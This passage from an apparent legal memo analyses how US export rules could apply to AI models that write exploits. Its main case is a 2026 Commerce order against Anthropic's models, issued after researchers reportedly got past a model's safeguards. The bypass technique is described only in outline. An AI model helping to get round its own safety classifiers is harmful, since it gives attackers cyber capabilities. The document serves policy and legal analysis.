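A developer has little chance of persuading a court to take its model off the list. Section 2778(h) of title 22 bars courts from reviewing the government's designation, by regulation, of items as defense articles. For that reason, the judge in Philip Karn's case about the encryption disk refused to decide whether the State Department had classified the disk correctly, but did consider Karn's constitutional claims. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit applied the same bar when several states challenged the transfer of control over files for 3D-printed guns to the Commerce Department.

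The bar on judicial review is less clear for decisions about a single product. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction of a man who had tried to export riflescopes to Indonesia, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew he needed a licence. The court also rejected the argument that an unpublished State Department decision settled whether ITAR covered the scope, and held that prosecutors had to prove that it did. By analogy, a developer charged with a crime might be able to contest an unpublished decision about its model. This is of little use to a company that wants to keep selling, since it would have to risk prosecution to get a hearing.

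### The Commerce entries for intrusion software

For a product outside ITAR, the closest entries under the EAR are those BIS added in 2021 for "intrusion software". The term covers software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it executes external instructions.

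Entry 4A005 covers systems specially designed or modified to generate, command, control or deliver intrusion software, and entry 4D004 covers software for the same purposes. Entry 4E001 covers some of the technology for developing intrusion software. BIS does not use these entries to control the intrusion software itself.

A model that writes a working exploit on request generates intrusion software in the everyday sense. Whether 4D004 covers the model depends on whether the company specially designed or modified it to do that, and Commerce's test for "specially designed" is nearly identical to ITAR's. Product A, the public assistant, is probably not covered because exploit writing is at most a by-product of its general programming skill. Product B is more likely to be covered if the company trained it to write exploits.

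Product B's defensive purpose helps less here than it does under ITAR. XI(b) requires that an item be designed for intelligence purposes, but 4D004 has no such condition, so a tool that writes exploits so that banks can test their own systems could still be covered. BIS is not known to have publicly decided whether a general model falls under the entry.

Even if it did, the company could often export without applying for a licence. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, in section 740.22 of the EAR, covers these items for most countries. It has four main limits:

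- It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.
- It excludes most government customers in a longer list of countries, which includes China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates.
- It excludes most private customers in a shorter list, which includes China and Russia, though they can still receive information for fixing vulnerabilities or responding to an attack.
- It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a system without its owner's permission.

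Under the exception, a Dutch bank could use Product B without a licence, whereas under ITAR the company would need DDTC's approval. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California could usually work on it too, because the limit on private recipients in China does not apply to deemed exports.

Commerce can also restrict a model that these entries do not cover. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the capabilities that worry it and place models with them in the "0Y521" series, a temporary classification for items not yet on the Commerce list. BIS did something similar in January 2020 with a narrow type of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. Exporting that software then required a licence for every country except Canada.

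The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a general rule before taking public comment. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on publication, and the public then had 60 days to comment.

### The June 2026 order

Commerce used an even faster method for Anthropic, an "is-informed letter". This is a notice in which BIS tells a company that it needs a licence for a named item, use or recipient. The requirement applies to that company at once, and BIS does not have to publish it.

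Anthropic received such a letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever located. Anthropic therefore could not use the cybersecurity exception for either model.

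The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could apply for licences through BIS's online system, and the requirement would last until BIS sent a new letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. According to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, officials feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

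The cause was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

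Unable to sort its users by nationality, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

Anthropic later tested the technique on older and weaker models. It reported that several could find the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. These are the company's own results, but they make it hard to argue that this particular finding justified restricting only Anthropic. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had got past one safeguard would soon reach Mythos 5's stronger abilities, which the weaker models lacked.

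### Partial permission and withdrawal

After a second letter from Lutnick on June 26, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in the letter's annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

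The government could easily revoke the permission. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5 remained restricted.

Lutnick announced on June 30 that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. At first it restored Mythos 5 only for the approved US organisations, and it kept negotiating with the government over its other partners.

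By then Anthropic's new classifier was blocking the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also offered the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers, so officials could approve them by name while Fable 5 was still offline. A developer would be better prepared to ask for the same treatment for Product B if it kept a current list of its customers, their owners and their foreign employees.

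Commerce could also reverse itself more easily than the State Department could have. If State had added the two models to the Munitions List, it would have had to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing them, and the whole episode lasted 18 days. It might have avoided the wait by suspending the control under section 126.2, but the models would still have been on the list.

### Whether the order was lawful

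The restriction was much wider than the regulation behind it. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter required a licence worldwide, even for a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but call a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

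The government's best argument is that a user in Canada might be working for someone in Beijing. That risk could justify strict checks on customers, but it is a weak reason to cut off every foreign person, including employees whom Anthropic already knew and could supervise.

The statutory ground has a different problem, which is that Commerce is not known to have put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through the process the law requires for identifying an emerging technology. The statute gives Commerce some support, because it lists telling a particular person that a licence is required as an example of an interim control. But it authorises such controls for technology that agencies have identified through an interagency process with public comment. In a letter dated June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public-notice process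 (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. He said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, he explained, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. He also denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, and said BIS had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

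Kessler's account is a reasonable defence of the letter under section 744.22, which lets BIS notify a company directly. It does not answer the House members' question about section 4817, the law Lutnick cited, which includes the interagency process. The order provides little evidence of how DDTC would classify the models, because the State Department did not formally review it.

Commerce has written to individual companies before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* objects mainly to the breadth of the order, since Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters often came before broader public restrictions, so a developer that hears of a letter to a competitor should consider whether its own model will be restricted next.

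All of this assumes that using a hosted model can be an export, but BIS's older opinions suggest it is not. Rozenshtein still found the government's legal framework "facially plausible", partly because the EAR cover intangible technology and partly because officials could argue that a blanket ban was a precaution against unreliable safeguards. He wrote before the text of the letter became public. The text shows a worldwide scope and no identification process, which make the order look considerably weaker.

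The government may also have treated Anthropic unequally. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already in a separate legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. This does not prove that officials were punishing the company, but it shows why Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

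### Why a strong legal argument may not help in time

Anthropic complied with the order within hours and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide. The court is not known to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

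The Export Control Reform Act also makes Commerce's decisions harder to challenge, because it exempts them from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company generally has to argue instead that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, as Legion does in claiming that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority. A company in Anthropic's position could make the same claim and might well win, but perhaps only after its model had become obsolete.

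HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. The June episode supports this, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had unusual bargaining power because government agencies and large companies wanted Mythos 5 back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. A small developer might wait much longer for an answer.

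The company would be better prepared if it already had the technical means to separate US persons from other users, because it could then keep serving US persons while it negotiates over access for everyone else. Its contracts should also allow it to suspend foreign customers without notice, because they may otherwise claim damages for an interruption that the company could not legally avoid.

### Voluntary review before release

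A developer can try to avoid such an order by involving the government earlier. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process for this. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models".

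Under the order, a developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The main benefit is time to fix problems before launch. If officials find a way around Product B's safeguards in February, the company can fix it before March rather than withdraw a product customers already use. The company also learns which officials to call when something goes wrong. But the threshold is classified, so the company may not know how close its next model is to it.

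The order gives no legal protection from either set of export rules. Under section 5, it does not impair any agency's legal authority, and it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing requirements for new models, but it does not ban them under other laws. Commerce's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act, and the State Department's come from the Arms Export Control Act. Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the President signed the order.

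The agencies involved are another reason not to treat the review as a classification. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead it. Commerce takes part through its standards institute, not BIS, and the order does not name the State Department for this work. Even if the NSA decides Product B is not a covered model, DDTC could still find that it performs like a listed hacking system. A finding that Product B is covered would not put it on the Munitions List, but DDTC might treat that finding as evidence of the model's abilities.

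Cooperating with the government before launch does not rule out controls. Anthropic worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, but Commerce still restricted the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners, and no similar letter to OpenAI is publicly known. The comparison suggests that officials care more about a staged release than about early testing alone, though they may also never have received an alarming report about GPT-5.6.

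Developers face pressure to take part in the voluntary review process. When a House member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that companies now know this, according to S&P Global. A developer can lawfully decline the review, but BIS will probably then look more closely at the release.

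Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration agreed on a fuller framework with the main AI companies at a White House meeting in August but kept the text private. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the President to publish it. Without the text, a company outside the original group cannot easily tell what officials expect of it or whether they treat its competitors the same way.

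### The September accord

On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord also refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations.

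Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord does not create legally binding rules. It therefore cannot serve as an export licence or settle whether a model is a defense article. A signatory that exported a controlled model would be in the same legal position as any other exporter.

The audits could still help indirectly if DDTC or BIS later investigated the company. A record of independent checks would help show that it had taken care, which can reduce a civil penalty. The audit reports would also describe the model's hacking abilities in detail, so the company should make sure they are consistent with what it tells DDTC. It should also restrict who can read them if they contain technical data.

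### Using early engagement well

For Product B, engaging with the government early is worth the delay, as long as the company does not treat this as permission. It should ask in writing whether BIS and DDTC have taken part in the review and whether either objects. A reassuring reply would not bind DDTC on classification, but it would make a sudden reversal harder to defend. If officials reply only by telephone, the company should send them a written summary of the call.

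The company should request a commodity jurisdiction determination separately, and earlier. If it plans to release Product B to its first outside partners on March 1, 2027, the government's 30-day review could begin as late as January 30. At the pace Glynn described, the company would have to file with DDTC between about December 8 and December 22 to have an answer by the launch.

The company also needs to keep any classified test findings out of the model's training. It could ask officials for an unclassified description of each problem, such as the type of request that got past a filter, and let its engineers reproduce the problem themselves.
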